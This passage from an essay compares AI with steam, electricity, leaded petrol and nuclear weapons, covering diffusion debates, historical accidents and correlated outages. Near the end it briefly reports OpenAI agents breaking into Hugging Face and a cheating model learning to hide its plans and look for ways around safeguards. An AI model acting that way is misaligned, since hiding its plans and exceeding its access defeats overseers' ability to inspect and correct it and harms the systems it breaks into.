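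Brynjolfsson and his colleagues applied their method to American data on computer hardware and software, and found that by the end of 2017 total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed. They had to infer the missing investment largely from companies' stock market values, so overpriced shares would make their estimate of it too high.

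The J-curve is a sensible reason not to write off AI because of a few disappointing years. It is also a convenient excuse, because a company that has wasted two years on a useless system has the same falling productivity as one that is about to benefit, and the two can be told apart only in later years.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument that AI will follow this history is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and expect that it may eventually automate most mental work, as machines automated most physical work. They call AI "normal" because they think this change will take decades and people will have many chances to shape it.

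They divide the process into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application turns those methods into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Diffusion is the spread of those products into use. It begins when individuals learn what a product is good for, and it ends when firms, professions and governments change their procedures, contracts and laws.

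Invention can be very fast, because a laboratory can test an idea against a benchmark in a day. Building a reliable product takes longer. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of models that pass the bar exam, which differs from lawyers' daily work. Diffusion is slower still, because a hospital can't learn from its mistakes as freely as a program that plays chess against itself. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, quotes the central claim of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change."

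Because AI brings benefits only when people use it, Narayanan and Kapoor think the slowest stage determines how soon those benefits arrive. A better model doesn't change a court's rules of evidence or a union's contract. They point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. They also think earlier software has sped up the easy parts of many jobs, so AI often saves time on steps that weren't causing the delay.

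People can have access to AI without using it much. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive, the whole economy gains between 0.125% and 0.875%, according to Narayanan.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is less convincing. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on a given day. They treat this as evidence that habits change slowly. But use rose dramatically in August 2025, when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. One software update could remove this barrier, so it is very different from having to replace the shafts in a factory.

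Their argument is about diffusion, not how capable AI will become, so they say that neither a disappointing model nor a brilliant one should change anyone's mind about it. This is consistent, but it makes their view hard to test with the evidence that gets the most attention. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

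### Why AI might spread faster

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario centred on self-improvement. In it, AI companies automate their own research and soon have systems far more capable than any person. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this account, in which progress happens inside a laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's, in which it depends on trying things out in the world and learning from what goes wrong.

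*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, argues that an AI company faces almost none of the usual barriers to diffusion. Its staff are experts in AI, few regulations restrict how they use it, and they can start using a new model as soon as it works. If AI speeds up the research that produces the next model, slow uptake in hospitals and courts won't slow that research down. Once the systems are capable enough, the companies can also use them to reduce the remaining barriers, for instance by helping officials cut red tape.

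The strongest objection to the comparison with electricity is that AI might supply some of the know-how whose absence held factories back. A dynamo could power the factory that made the next dynamo, but it couldn't design one or teach a mill owner how to rearrange his machines. An AI system can already do some of both. A firm that doesn't know how to reorganise its claims department can ask the model for a plan and have it write the software and the training manual.

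Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits lie outside the AI system. Finding out whether a drug is safe over five years takes at least five years, even with AI, and a model needs someone else's permission to prescribe the drug. They add that AI development already relies heavily on AI, so they expect its role to grow gradually. The *AI 2027* team also expects gradual change, but expects it to happen very fast. The main disagreement is over how much of the work of improving AI depends on slow experiments in the outside world.

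The *AI 2027* team also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions. Hospitals took years to adopt programs that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and one widely used program missed two-thirds of cases. But doctors simply started using ChatGPT, and the team cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. The team argues that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads, because a model that works like a junior colleague is easy to fit into almost any job.

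Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, by the American Medical Association, in which most doctors used AI but only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys probably covered different questions and different doctors. Either way, a doctor who checks an idea with ChatGPT has adopted a useful tool, but her hospital still schedules, treats and bills patients as it did before.

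Bold users of a technology can force others to adopt it, but only where they compete for the same customers. Early tractor owners lowered crop prices for every farmer, yet many farms kept their horses for decades. Software companies compete much more on speed than courts or state schools do, so AI could transform some parts of the economy long before others.

The other big difference from electricity is that AI can spread over the internet. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, say this lets AI reach the whole world almost at once, whereas steam and electricity took decades to spread. They point out that ChatGPT had over 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Two months is long enough for curious people to try an app but not for anyone to reorganise their work around it. They also say that ChatGPT took another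 year to reach 200 million users, so its growth had slowed sharply.

The slowdown didn't last, and by October 2025 OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that existing networks remove only one obstacle. They admit that instant deployment probably speeds up diffusion slightly, but they think it mostly makes AI seem to spread faster than it does. People now have to decide about each new feature as soon as they hear of it, whereas computers were once so expensive that people had years to decide whether to buy one.

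### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of what they call strong AGI, meaning systems that can do virtually everything a top human expert can do on a computer, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect that when AI automates one part of a job or of AI research, some other part will hold up the work. They expect research to speed up, but not dramatically.

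Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within the next decade. They accept that their own view would have failed in that case, but they don't expect it because they think such a system would have to learn from long use in the real world. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI.

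Both groups therefore expect early 2029 to look basically like 2025, with people still doing most jobs. They thought AI systems might match the best humans on nearly all of 2025's benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but still sometimes fail to book a flight. Progress on benchmarks is on track so far. ARC Prize runs a set of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. On the test setup that ARC Prize treats as comparable between models, the best model scored under 1% in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

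The two sides also agree on policy. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Neither would let current AI control critical systems, and both think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They also want governments to watch for any company making very rapid progress in secret.

### Workers have moved faster than firms

Esposito and Zhang have tried to compare AI and earlier technologies on a common timeline. Both work at micro1, a company that supplies people to train AI models, so they have a stake in the subject, but most of their figures come from public surveys. They identify a breakthrough and a first usable product for each technology and, for computing and AI, the point when each became a mass standard.

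By one count, electricity took 14 years to get from Edison's power station in 1882 to the transmission line from Niagara Falls in 1896. Computing took six years to get from the microprocessor in 1971 to the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, and another four to the IBM PC. AI took about six years to get from AlexNet, a program that won an image-recognition contest in late 2012, to OpenAI's GPT-2 in early 2019, and nearly four more to ChatGPT. By this measure, AI has developed at almost the same speed as computing did.

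The result depends heavily on the dates used. Edison's power station was selling electricity in 1882, so it could itself count as a usable product. GPT-2 is an even odder choice, because hardly anyone used it at work. The table therefore also gives times measured from the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Share of workers using it for their job | Years since first usable product | Years since mass standard |
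|---|---|---|
| Computers: 25% in 1984 | 7 | 3 |
| Computers: 46% in 1993 | 16 | 12 |
| Internet: 42% in 2001 | 6 | – |
| Generative AI: 33% in mid-2024 | 5 | under 2 |
| Generative AI: 45% in spring 2026 | 7 | 3.5 |

On the first clock, AI is spreading among workers about as fast as the internet did and much faster than the computer. On the second, it has taken three and a half years to reach a level that took the computer twelve. Narayanan told the podcast *Hard Fork* that technology adoption doesn't seem to be getting faster. His claim is hard to reconcile with these figures if adoption means the share of people who use a technology at all, but it is stronger if adoption means how much they use it. Someone who bought an office computer in 1984 had spent thousands of dollars and probably used it every day, whereas someone who asks a chatbot one question a week also counts as a user.

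Firms are further behind. The Census Bureau found that 3.7% of American businesses with employees were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10% in October 2025. The next month it began asking about AI use in any part of the business, and the figure jumped to 17%, mostly because the question had changed. Under the new question, the share rose to 24% by October 2026.

The Census figure counts a plumbing business with five employees the same as a bank, and most businesses are small, so it understates how many people work for a firm that uses AI. But this explains only part of the gap between 45% of workers and 24% of firms. A worker can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, while a firm that wants to rely on one has to consider its data, its contracts and who is responsible for mistakes.

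Both sides can cite this gap as evidence. In the *AI 2027* view, people are bypassing slow institutions. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, individuals have learned to use a tool but their organisations have barely changed, as in the early years of the electric factory. The second view fits the productivity figures better, because large gains would normally require firms to change too.

### More code, but not much more software

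Programming should be the best case for rapid gains. Programmers like new tools, their work is already digital, and they can test what AI produces. In September 2026 MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

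One would expect this if writing code was never the main obstacle. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works, fix what breaks and persuade people to use it. Esposito and Zhang likewise argue that a founder with a working prototype may still have no customers, no approvals and no way to reach buyers.

DeLong offers a neat piece of arithmetic about the extra checking. Suppose AI lets everyone write three times as fast, but people then have three times as much to read. Someone who spends a share *w* of the day writing and the rest reading now needs

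*w*/3 + 3(1 − *w*)

of a day for the same work. This comes to exactly one day when *w* is three-quarters. Anyone who used to spend less than three-quarters of the day writing ends up with more to do. A programmer who splits the day evenly between writing code and reviewing colleagues' code would need a day and two-thirds.

The calculation assumes that the programmer writes no more than before while everyone else writes three times as much. It also leaves out AI's help with reading, though a reviewer who relies on that help has to trust one model to catch another's mistakes. Even without these assumptions, if AI speeds up one step, the total gain depends on how much time the other steps take.

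The study may also miss some benefits. A shop owner who gets an AI agent to write a small program for tracking her stock has no reason to release it, so nobody else will download it. Free or private uses like this can make people better off without affecting sales figures or national income. As with the dynamo, software companies may also not have reorganised yet. A company that began by having AI write code may later find ways to automate testing and shorten its approval process.

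### What each side would find hard to explain

Most current evidence can't settle the argument, because both sides predicted it. Slow adoption by firms and a modest rise in software releases fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view very well, but *AI 2027* also expects other steps to cause delays until AI can do all of them. Payroll data don't settle it either. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI would cut paid working hours by 4.6% almost at once, and no such drop had occurred by early 2026. But they admit that the same data would fit AI spreading over seven years or having no effect on payrolls at all.

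Narayanan and Kapoor would have trouble explaining a general AI system that people could use at work without much adjustment. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has said that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. The agents of late 2026 attempt nearly everything such an assistant would do. They aren't yet reliable enough on long tasks to clearly meet his test, but they come close enough to be awkward for his view.

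Earlier technologies would be an even poorer guide to AI if cautious institutions adopted it quickly. Suppose hospitals and banks in many countries let AI make important decisions within a year or two of a new model's release, and productivity in the richest countries then grew by 5% or more a year for several years. That would have no precedent in the history of steam, electricity or computers. American productivity grew by only about 3% a year at the height of the computer boom.

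*AI is not normal technology* fairly points out that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI may still be a different kind of thing from earlier technologies. A decade of slow change would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view on timing, but it wouldn't show that the next decade would also be slow.

*AI 2027* would be hard to defend if AI companies automated most of their research and progress hardly accelerated. These companies have the most skilled users and the fewest outside restrictions, so caution in hospitals or delays in courts couldn't explain the result. METR's researchers estimated a rough doubling in speed at Anthropic. That is too small an increase to prove *AI 2027* right, and both sides expected about that much from AI that does only part of the research.

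The team would also struggle to explain a long period in which the boldest companies gained no advantage over more cautious rivals. If firms that handed most of their work to agents in 2026 were no more profitable by 2030 than those that waited, the boldest users would not determine how quickly others adopted agents. Their rivals could take their time, as mill owners did when the first electric motors merely turned the old shafts.

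## What do earlier general-purpose technologies suggest about the risks of AI?

A technology can do harm long before it brings much benefit. Exploding steam boilers killed people decades before steam contributed much to British economic growth. Accidents are only one kind of harm. In the early Industrial Revolution, output grew for two generations while wages barely moved. Other technologies slowly poisoned people or changed how countries fought wars. These harms varied widely in how long they took to notice and how hard they were to correct.

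### Exploding boilers

James Watt ran his steam engines at low pressure, between 5 and 15 pounds per square inch, because he thought high-pressure boilers would explode. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in America and Richard Trevithick in England introduced high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and economical. Owners put them on steamboats, where bursting boilers scalded people or threw them overboard to drown. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

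Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, compared this history with that of software in an article reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers soon understood how steam worked in the engine but knew little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices. When a boiler burst, people usually blamed the operator rather than the designer.

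One popular theory was that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to disprove this, partly by blowing up boilers in a quarry. But few people who worked on the rivers heard about it. According to Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. Its findings reached a wide readership in 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report that included long extracts from the original.

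Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, soon after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati. Inspectors had to examine boilers twice a year, but the law didn't specify what to look for. Their only pay for the job was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each inspection, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent.

A second law, in 1852, was much stricter. The government now paid the inspectors, who could license engineers and order repairs. Every year they had to test each boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Each boat also needed a safety valve in a locked case, so the crew couldn't tamper with it.

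Langlois and colleagues estimated the number of explosions and deaths per mile travelled by passengers and crew on the western rivers. The totals in the table are their rates multiplied by their estimates of distance.

| Year | Miles travelled by passengers and crew | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 million | 4 | 30 | 60 |
| 1840 | 768 million | 7 | 45 | 6 |
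| 1850 | 1,624 million | 16 | 256 | 16 |
| 1853 | 2,295 million | 5 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 1860 | 2,777 million | 6 | 111 | 4 |

Between 1825 and 1850, travelling a mile by steamboat became much safer, but the number of deaths rose more than eightfold because people travelled so much more. The same could happen with AI agents. If their error rate halves while people give them ten times as much work, they will make five times as many errors.

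The 1838 law had no measurable effect. The 1852 law seems to have helped, although better pumps and better-informed engineers were already making boilers safer. Langlois and colleagues estimate that without the 1852 law there would have been more than four times as many explosions in 1853, but less than twice as many in 1860. They projected the earlier trend forward, so their estimates become less certain with each year.

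The law didn't cover boilers in factories, where insurers did some of the government's work. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, had a strong reason to find dangerous boilers before they exploded. In January 1871 its inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023), a reprint of the original report. The company, now called HSB, says its standards quickly became the specifications for boiler design.

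Insurance alone didn't prevent enough boiler explosions, because owners could go without it. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s. In 1905 an old backup boiler exploded, wrecking a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killing 58 people. Massachusetts published boiler rules in 1908. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, the society followed with a national code in 1915, which most states later wrote into law. Britain had enforced high standards earlier. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States, which had only about twice Britain's population.

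Leveson thinks software has repeated part of this history, because computers improved much faster than engineers' ability to write safe programs for them. In the 1980s, the makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out the usual mechanical safety devices because they trusted the software to do the same job. The machine gave six people massive overdoses. Thirty years later, Leveson reported in *The Therac-25* that engineers were still often replacing such devices with software.

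Her advice is to keep safety systems simple. A Canadian nuclear power station used about 6,000 lines of plain code to shut down its reactor, while a British design used 100,000 and mixed the shutdown system with the ordinary controls. Nobody can make a large language model simple, and its developers understand it less well than engineers understood either of those programs. But they can use a short, separate program to decide whether an AI agent may delete a file or make a payment.

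The causes of the boiler explosions are also present in AI. Companies are selling a profitable machine whose failures they only partly understand, and users save time by switching off its safeguards. But everyone on the river knew when a boiler had burst, while an AI system that gives slightly wrong medical advice to thousands of people may leave no obvious accident to investigate.

### When wages stood still

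British workers waited a long time for a share of the gains from industrialisation. In a 2009 paper, the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. He called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

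Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew to about 2.8 times its original level and wages to 2.5 times, so workers as a group nearly caught up. But someone who started work in 1780 would have been old or dead by the time wages began to rise quickly.

Allen's explanation is that the new machines greatly increased the need for capital, and that savings came mainly from profits. Profits took a growing share of income until the country had built up enough capital for wages to rise with output.

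Historians disagree about how long the pause lasted and even whether it happened. Their estimates depend heavily on what they think workers bought, because a price index that gives more weight to expensive food makes real wages look lower. Gregory Clark used different prices from Charles Feinstein, whose pessimistic estimates influenced Allen, and found faster wage growth. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf pointed out in 2019 that most wage records give a day's pay, so historians have to guess how many days people worked. Workers on yearly contracts seem to have done better, although people may have earned more partly by working more.

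Nicholas Crafts estimates that steam added almost nothing to British growth before 1830, so it can't have been the main cause of the pause. Other possible causes include spinning machines, which came earlier, fast population growth, and wars with France that made food expensive. The episode shows that a country can grow richer for decades without most workers noticing much improvement, but it doesn't show that general-purpose technologies usually cause this.

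AI also requires enormous investment, so Allen's mechanism could operate again. The hopeful part of his account is less certain to repeat, because Victorian machines needed people to run them and AI may not. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose work Knowable Magazine describes, argue that societies must act deliberately to share AI's benefits.

### Lead in the petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which let carmakers build more powerful engines. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and health researchers warned that car exhaust would spread lead through the streets. But a government committee examined drivers and garage workers, found no clear cases of poisoning, and concluded in 1926 that there were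 no good grounds for a ban.

The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. The total depends on extrapolating from studies of lead in children's blood. Even if it is right, no parent could have noticed a loss of two or three points in one child.

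AI could do gradual harm, as lead did, if it slightly weakened the skills of millions of students. To detect this, researchers would have to test students working without AI year after year, much as they tracked lead in blood, and compare the results with scores from before AI spread.

Energy use is another possible slow harm. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro, 2025) calculates that England and Wales produced 21 cents of output per kilowatt-hour before industrialisation and only 11 cents in its early stages. The paper attributes the fall to inefficient machines that people adopted before scientists understood them, and suggests AI could have a similar effect. One case is weak evidence, especially as Italy showed no such fall. Output per unit of energy has also risen almost every year for decades in rich countries, and the International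 Energy Agency estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. AI would have to grow enormously to reverse that trend, but it could strain local power and water supplies much sooner.

### Electricity and war

In "Engines of Power" (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that electricity's military effects were broad, slow to arrive and often indirect. People who worry about AI in war often picture a single new weapon, such as a swarm of drones, but Ding and Dafoe think this misses most of a general-purpose technology's effects on armies.

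Armies were already sending orders by telegraph in the 1850s. Radio later let commanders direct tanks and aircraft on the move, but it did not have its full effect until the Second World War. Electricity also changed war through ordinary industry. American factories, which by then ran mostly on electric motors, built about 300,000 military aircraft during the war. These were made largely of aluminium, which takes a great deal of electricity to produce.

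Ding and Dafoe conclude that general-purpose technologies favour countries with a strong industrial base in those technologies. The country that gains most from AI may therefore be the one whose engineers, hospitals and shipyards use it well, rather than the one that builds the first AI weapon. This makes the military risk hard to control by treaty, because governments can agree to ban a particular weapon, but none would agree to ban software that also schedules trains. Each government may also rush ahead with AI for fear that its rivals' civilian progress will become military power.

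They may understate how quickly some of these changes could come. Armies had to manufacture radios and train people to use them, but a government that wants AI to search for weaknesses in an enemy's computers already has the computers it needs, and can use a better model soon after it appears.

### Why it gets harder to change course

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

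Leaded petrol was one of his examples. Carmakers had designed engines that needed the fuel, and refineries had organised production around it. In the United States, the push to remove lead came partly from efforts to reduce smog. From 1975, most new cars there had catalytic converters for this purpose, and lead ruined them, so petrol stations had to sell unleaded fuel as well.

The case also shows that ignorance isn't always the main obstacle. Researchers warned about lead in exhaust in the 1920s, when few cars depended on leaded fuel. They couldn't prove that small doses did harm, and the government didn't require the manufacturers to prove that they were safe. With AI, too, it matters a great deal who must provide the evidence while change is still easy.

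Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies that people could correct cheaply if they proved harmful. A hospital that adopts AI could keep its records in a form that other software can read, and have some staff practise working without the AI. These precautions cost money every year and may never be needed, so a hospital under pressure to cut spending will be tempted to drop them.

The historian Thomas Hughes called the force behind this problem "technological momentum". Society can shape a young system easily, but a mature one is harder to change because factories, trained staff and investors depend on it. Hughes's example was the German chemical company BASF, which began making ammonia at very high pressure in 1913. After the First World War, its engineers looked for other uses for their skills and equipment, turning first to wood alcohol and then to making petrol from coal. This petrol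 was too expensive to compete with oil, but in December 1933 IG Farben, which BASF had joined, signed a contract with the Nazi government that guaranteed a price for it. Hughes didn't think momentum made the contract inevitable, but it gave the company a strong reason to want one.

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argue that AI is better described as a "large technical system", Hughes's term, than as a general-purpose technology. The description is a very good fit for data centres and the power stations that supply them, but a weaker fit for the models, because a customer can sometimes replace one company's model with another's in a few days. A society might therefore find it easy to change AI suppliers but very hard to reduce its use of AI, since changing suppliers keeps the data centres in use and doesn't require customers to rehire the staff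 they had before.

### When many users fail at once

Dependence is also dangerous when many users can lose what they depend on at once, as happened in the horse influenza of 1872. Suppose each of 100 hospitals loses its computer system on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about one hospital is down on a typical day, and its patients can go to another. If all 100 share one system, the average number of hospitals down per day is the same, but they all go down on the same day and patients have nowhere else to go.

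On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and many needed manual repair. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the damage was severe because so many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion.

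CrowdStrike's customers had bought the software to make their computers safer. The company could have limited the spread of this fault by first sending the update to a small group of machines, as it later began to do.

Amazon's cloud outage of 20 October 2025 began with a conflict between automatic programs that maintained a directory telling computers where to find a database service in northern Virginia. One program ran late and replaced a newer entry with an old one. Another then deleted the old entry as out of date, leaving the entry blank. Amazon took about 15 hours to restore normal service. Snapchat, several British banks and the AI search company Perplexity all had trouble, and some owners of internet-connected beds couldn't adjust them. Many of the people affected probably didn't know that they depended on Amazon's computers in Virginia.

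AI companies have had failures of their own. On 10 June 2025, many people couldn't use ChatGPT for much of the day after a routine update disconnected a large number of OpenAI's servers from the network. This was a nuisance for someone drafting a letter, who could wait or use another chatbot. A similar outage would be much more serious for a company that had replaced its customer service staff with AI agents, especially if other AI providers didn't have enough computing power to serve all of OpenAI's users at once.

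A second supplier may also share a weakness with the first. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users, so a firm that paid for both as a precaution could still have lost access to both.

People notice an outage, but they may not notice a shared model's mistakes. If many banks use the same model to assess loans, it may wrongly reject the same customer at every bank while all the computers work normally. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that competing employers who all choose the more accurate hiring program can end up with worse employees overall than if each had used its own less accurate method. Different methods make different mistakes, so one employer can hire a good candidate whom another has missed.

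### Will society learn from accidents again?

Economists have good reasons to expect institutions to catch up with AI. Trajtenberg (2017), in *AI as the next GPT*, says that dismal prophecies about great technologies rarely come true. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, finds that societies eventually learned to govern the disruptions caused by writing, the printing press, industrialisation and the internet. The history of the steam boiler supports this view, since Americans found the causes of explosions, passed a weak law, replaced it with a better one and then wrote a national code.

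Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that general-purpose technologies have usually transformed economies, politics and war, but gradually and in stages, because many obstacles slow them down. Slow change leaves time to learn from early mistakes. But Garfinkel also argues that AI could be a "revolutionary technology" if it ultimately replaces human labour in most fields. The Industrial Revolution would then be a better comparison than electricity alone, and there are very few changes of that size to learn from.

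The historical record also comes from survivors. If a technology had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to add it to Makrehchi's list. If ten technologies had each carried a 10% risk of destroying civilisation, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9^10) of surviving them all, and the survivors would see ten successes out of ten. Philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken the survivors' confidence. This selection effect hardly changes what we can learn from smaller accidents, such as boiler explosions, because plenty of people survived to record them.

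Learning also took a long time. Effective steamboat rules came 52 years after Watt's patent expired, and the national boiler code came 63 years after that. Langlois and colleagues note that the western steamboat engine had reached its basic form by the end of the 1830s, so mechanics could improve one design for decades. AI companies replace their models within months, and a lesson about one model may not apply to the next.

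AI companies can learn faster in some ways, though. A company can correct every copy of a model in a day, while an engineer in 1850 had to repair boilers one at a time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outside investigators published their findings within two months. But a quick correction only works if someone has found the cause. The Franklin Institute needed six years to study boilers, which could not mislead investigators as an AI model might.

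AI may be harder to study than boilers because an AI system can pursue a task and look for ways around its safeguards. OpenAI's cheating model, for example, learned to hide its plans. An inspection that works once may therefore work less well after developers have used its results to train the next model. The history of steam and electricity doesn't show how to deal with this problem.

People learn well from accidents that are common, limited and easy to trace. Many AI accidents will probably be like that, and for these the boiler is an encouraging precedent. It is much less reassuring about an accident so large that society couldn't recover. Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that as systems become more destructive, engineers must put more effort into preventing the first accident.

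### What nuclear weapons can still teach

Nuclear weapons, which people who fear a first accident often cite as the precedent for AI, aren't a general-purpose technology. Ordinary businesses don't use them, and they haven't led to new products across the economy. Nuclear reactors have peaceful uses, but they supply only about 9% of the world's electricity, and most of their customers couldn't distinguish that electricity from electricity made with coal.

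Nuclear weapons are much easier to control than AI. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, which is difficult to make and has few uses. Makrehchi notes that AI models, however, spread easily once someone releases them. RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* likewise distinguishes controlling physical things from controlling things like software. Training the largest models still takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of power, which inspectors could measure, but copies of a finished model would be far harder to count.

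Nuclear engineers have more to teach about preventing accidents. In a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Leveson describes three principles they used to prevent accidental detonations. Isolation uses barriers to keep stray electricity away from the detonator. Incompatibility means that only an unusual signal, which a short circuit or lightning is very unlikely to produce, can arm the bomb. Inoperability means that parts essential for detonation fail early in a fire, before the heat can destroy the barriers. The engineers applied these principles with simple mechanical devices and avoided software.

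These principles were tested when American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Some luck may have been involved, and two crashes can't prove that a design is safe.

A bomb is easier to protect than an AI agent because its engineers need to prevent only one event. A useful agent needs to do thousands of things, and a harmful action may look exactly like a normal one. Still, a bank could isolate the most dangerous actions, such as moving large sums or changing the agent's own permissions, behind a device that the agent can't operate. The bank would have to accept some delay whenever the agent had a good reason to take one of these actions.

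## Is there a precedent for depending on something more capable than people?

People have never depended on a machine that could plan better than its owners. Even a nuclear bomb, for example, has barriers to stop a fire from detonating it, and the fire can't look for a way around them. People who expect AI to plan better than its owners have therefore turned to biology for precedents. Many of their comparisons put people in the animal's place, as Leontief did when he compared workers to horses, but people could lose control over their own future as well as their jobs.

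### Butler's horses and dogs

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving as animals do, only much faster, because people kept the most useful ones and improved them. In time, he predicted, people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

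Butler suggested that people might live quite comfortably under the rule of machines. People depend on their animals and mostly treat them kindly, and machines would likewise depend on people to build, fuel and mend them. This would last until machines could reproduce by themselves. That seemed very remote to him, although he noticed that machines were already helping to make other machines. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if readers thought this impossible, it proved that "the mischief is already done".

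The letter is satirical, but Butler developed the idea further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). He recalls in a later preface that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel, the people of one country have destroyed all their recent machines because a professor convinced them that machines would supplant humanity. The professor claims that people would die out within six weeks if they lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more.

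He also explains why nobody would resist in time. People who use machines where they are profitable do better than those who refuse, so each step toward dependence looks sensible. "Our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches," he warns. Another Erewhonian replies that machines are only extra limbs, and that a man with a spade has a longer forearm. This is close to Clark and Chalmers's argument about Otto's notebook, but it does not stop the Erewhonians from destroying their machines.

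The professor has an ingenious answer to people who say that machines can't reproduce. Red clover can't reproduce without bumblebees, yet nobody says that it has no reproductive system. Machines could go on multiplying through people in the same way.

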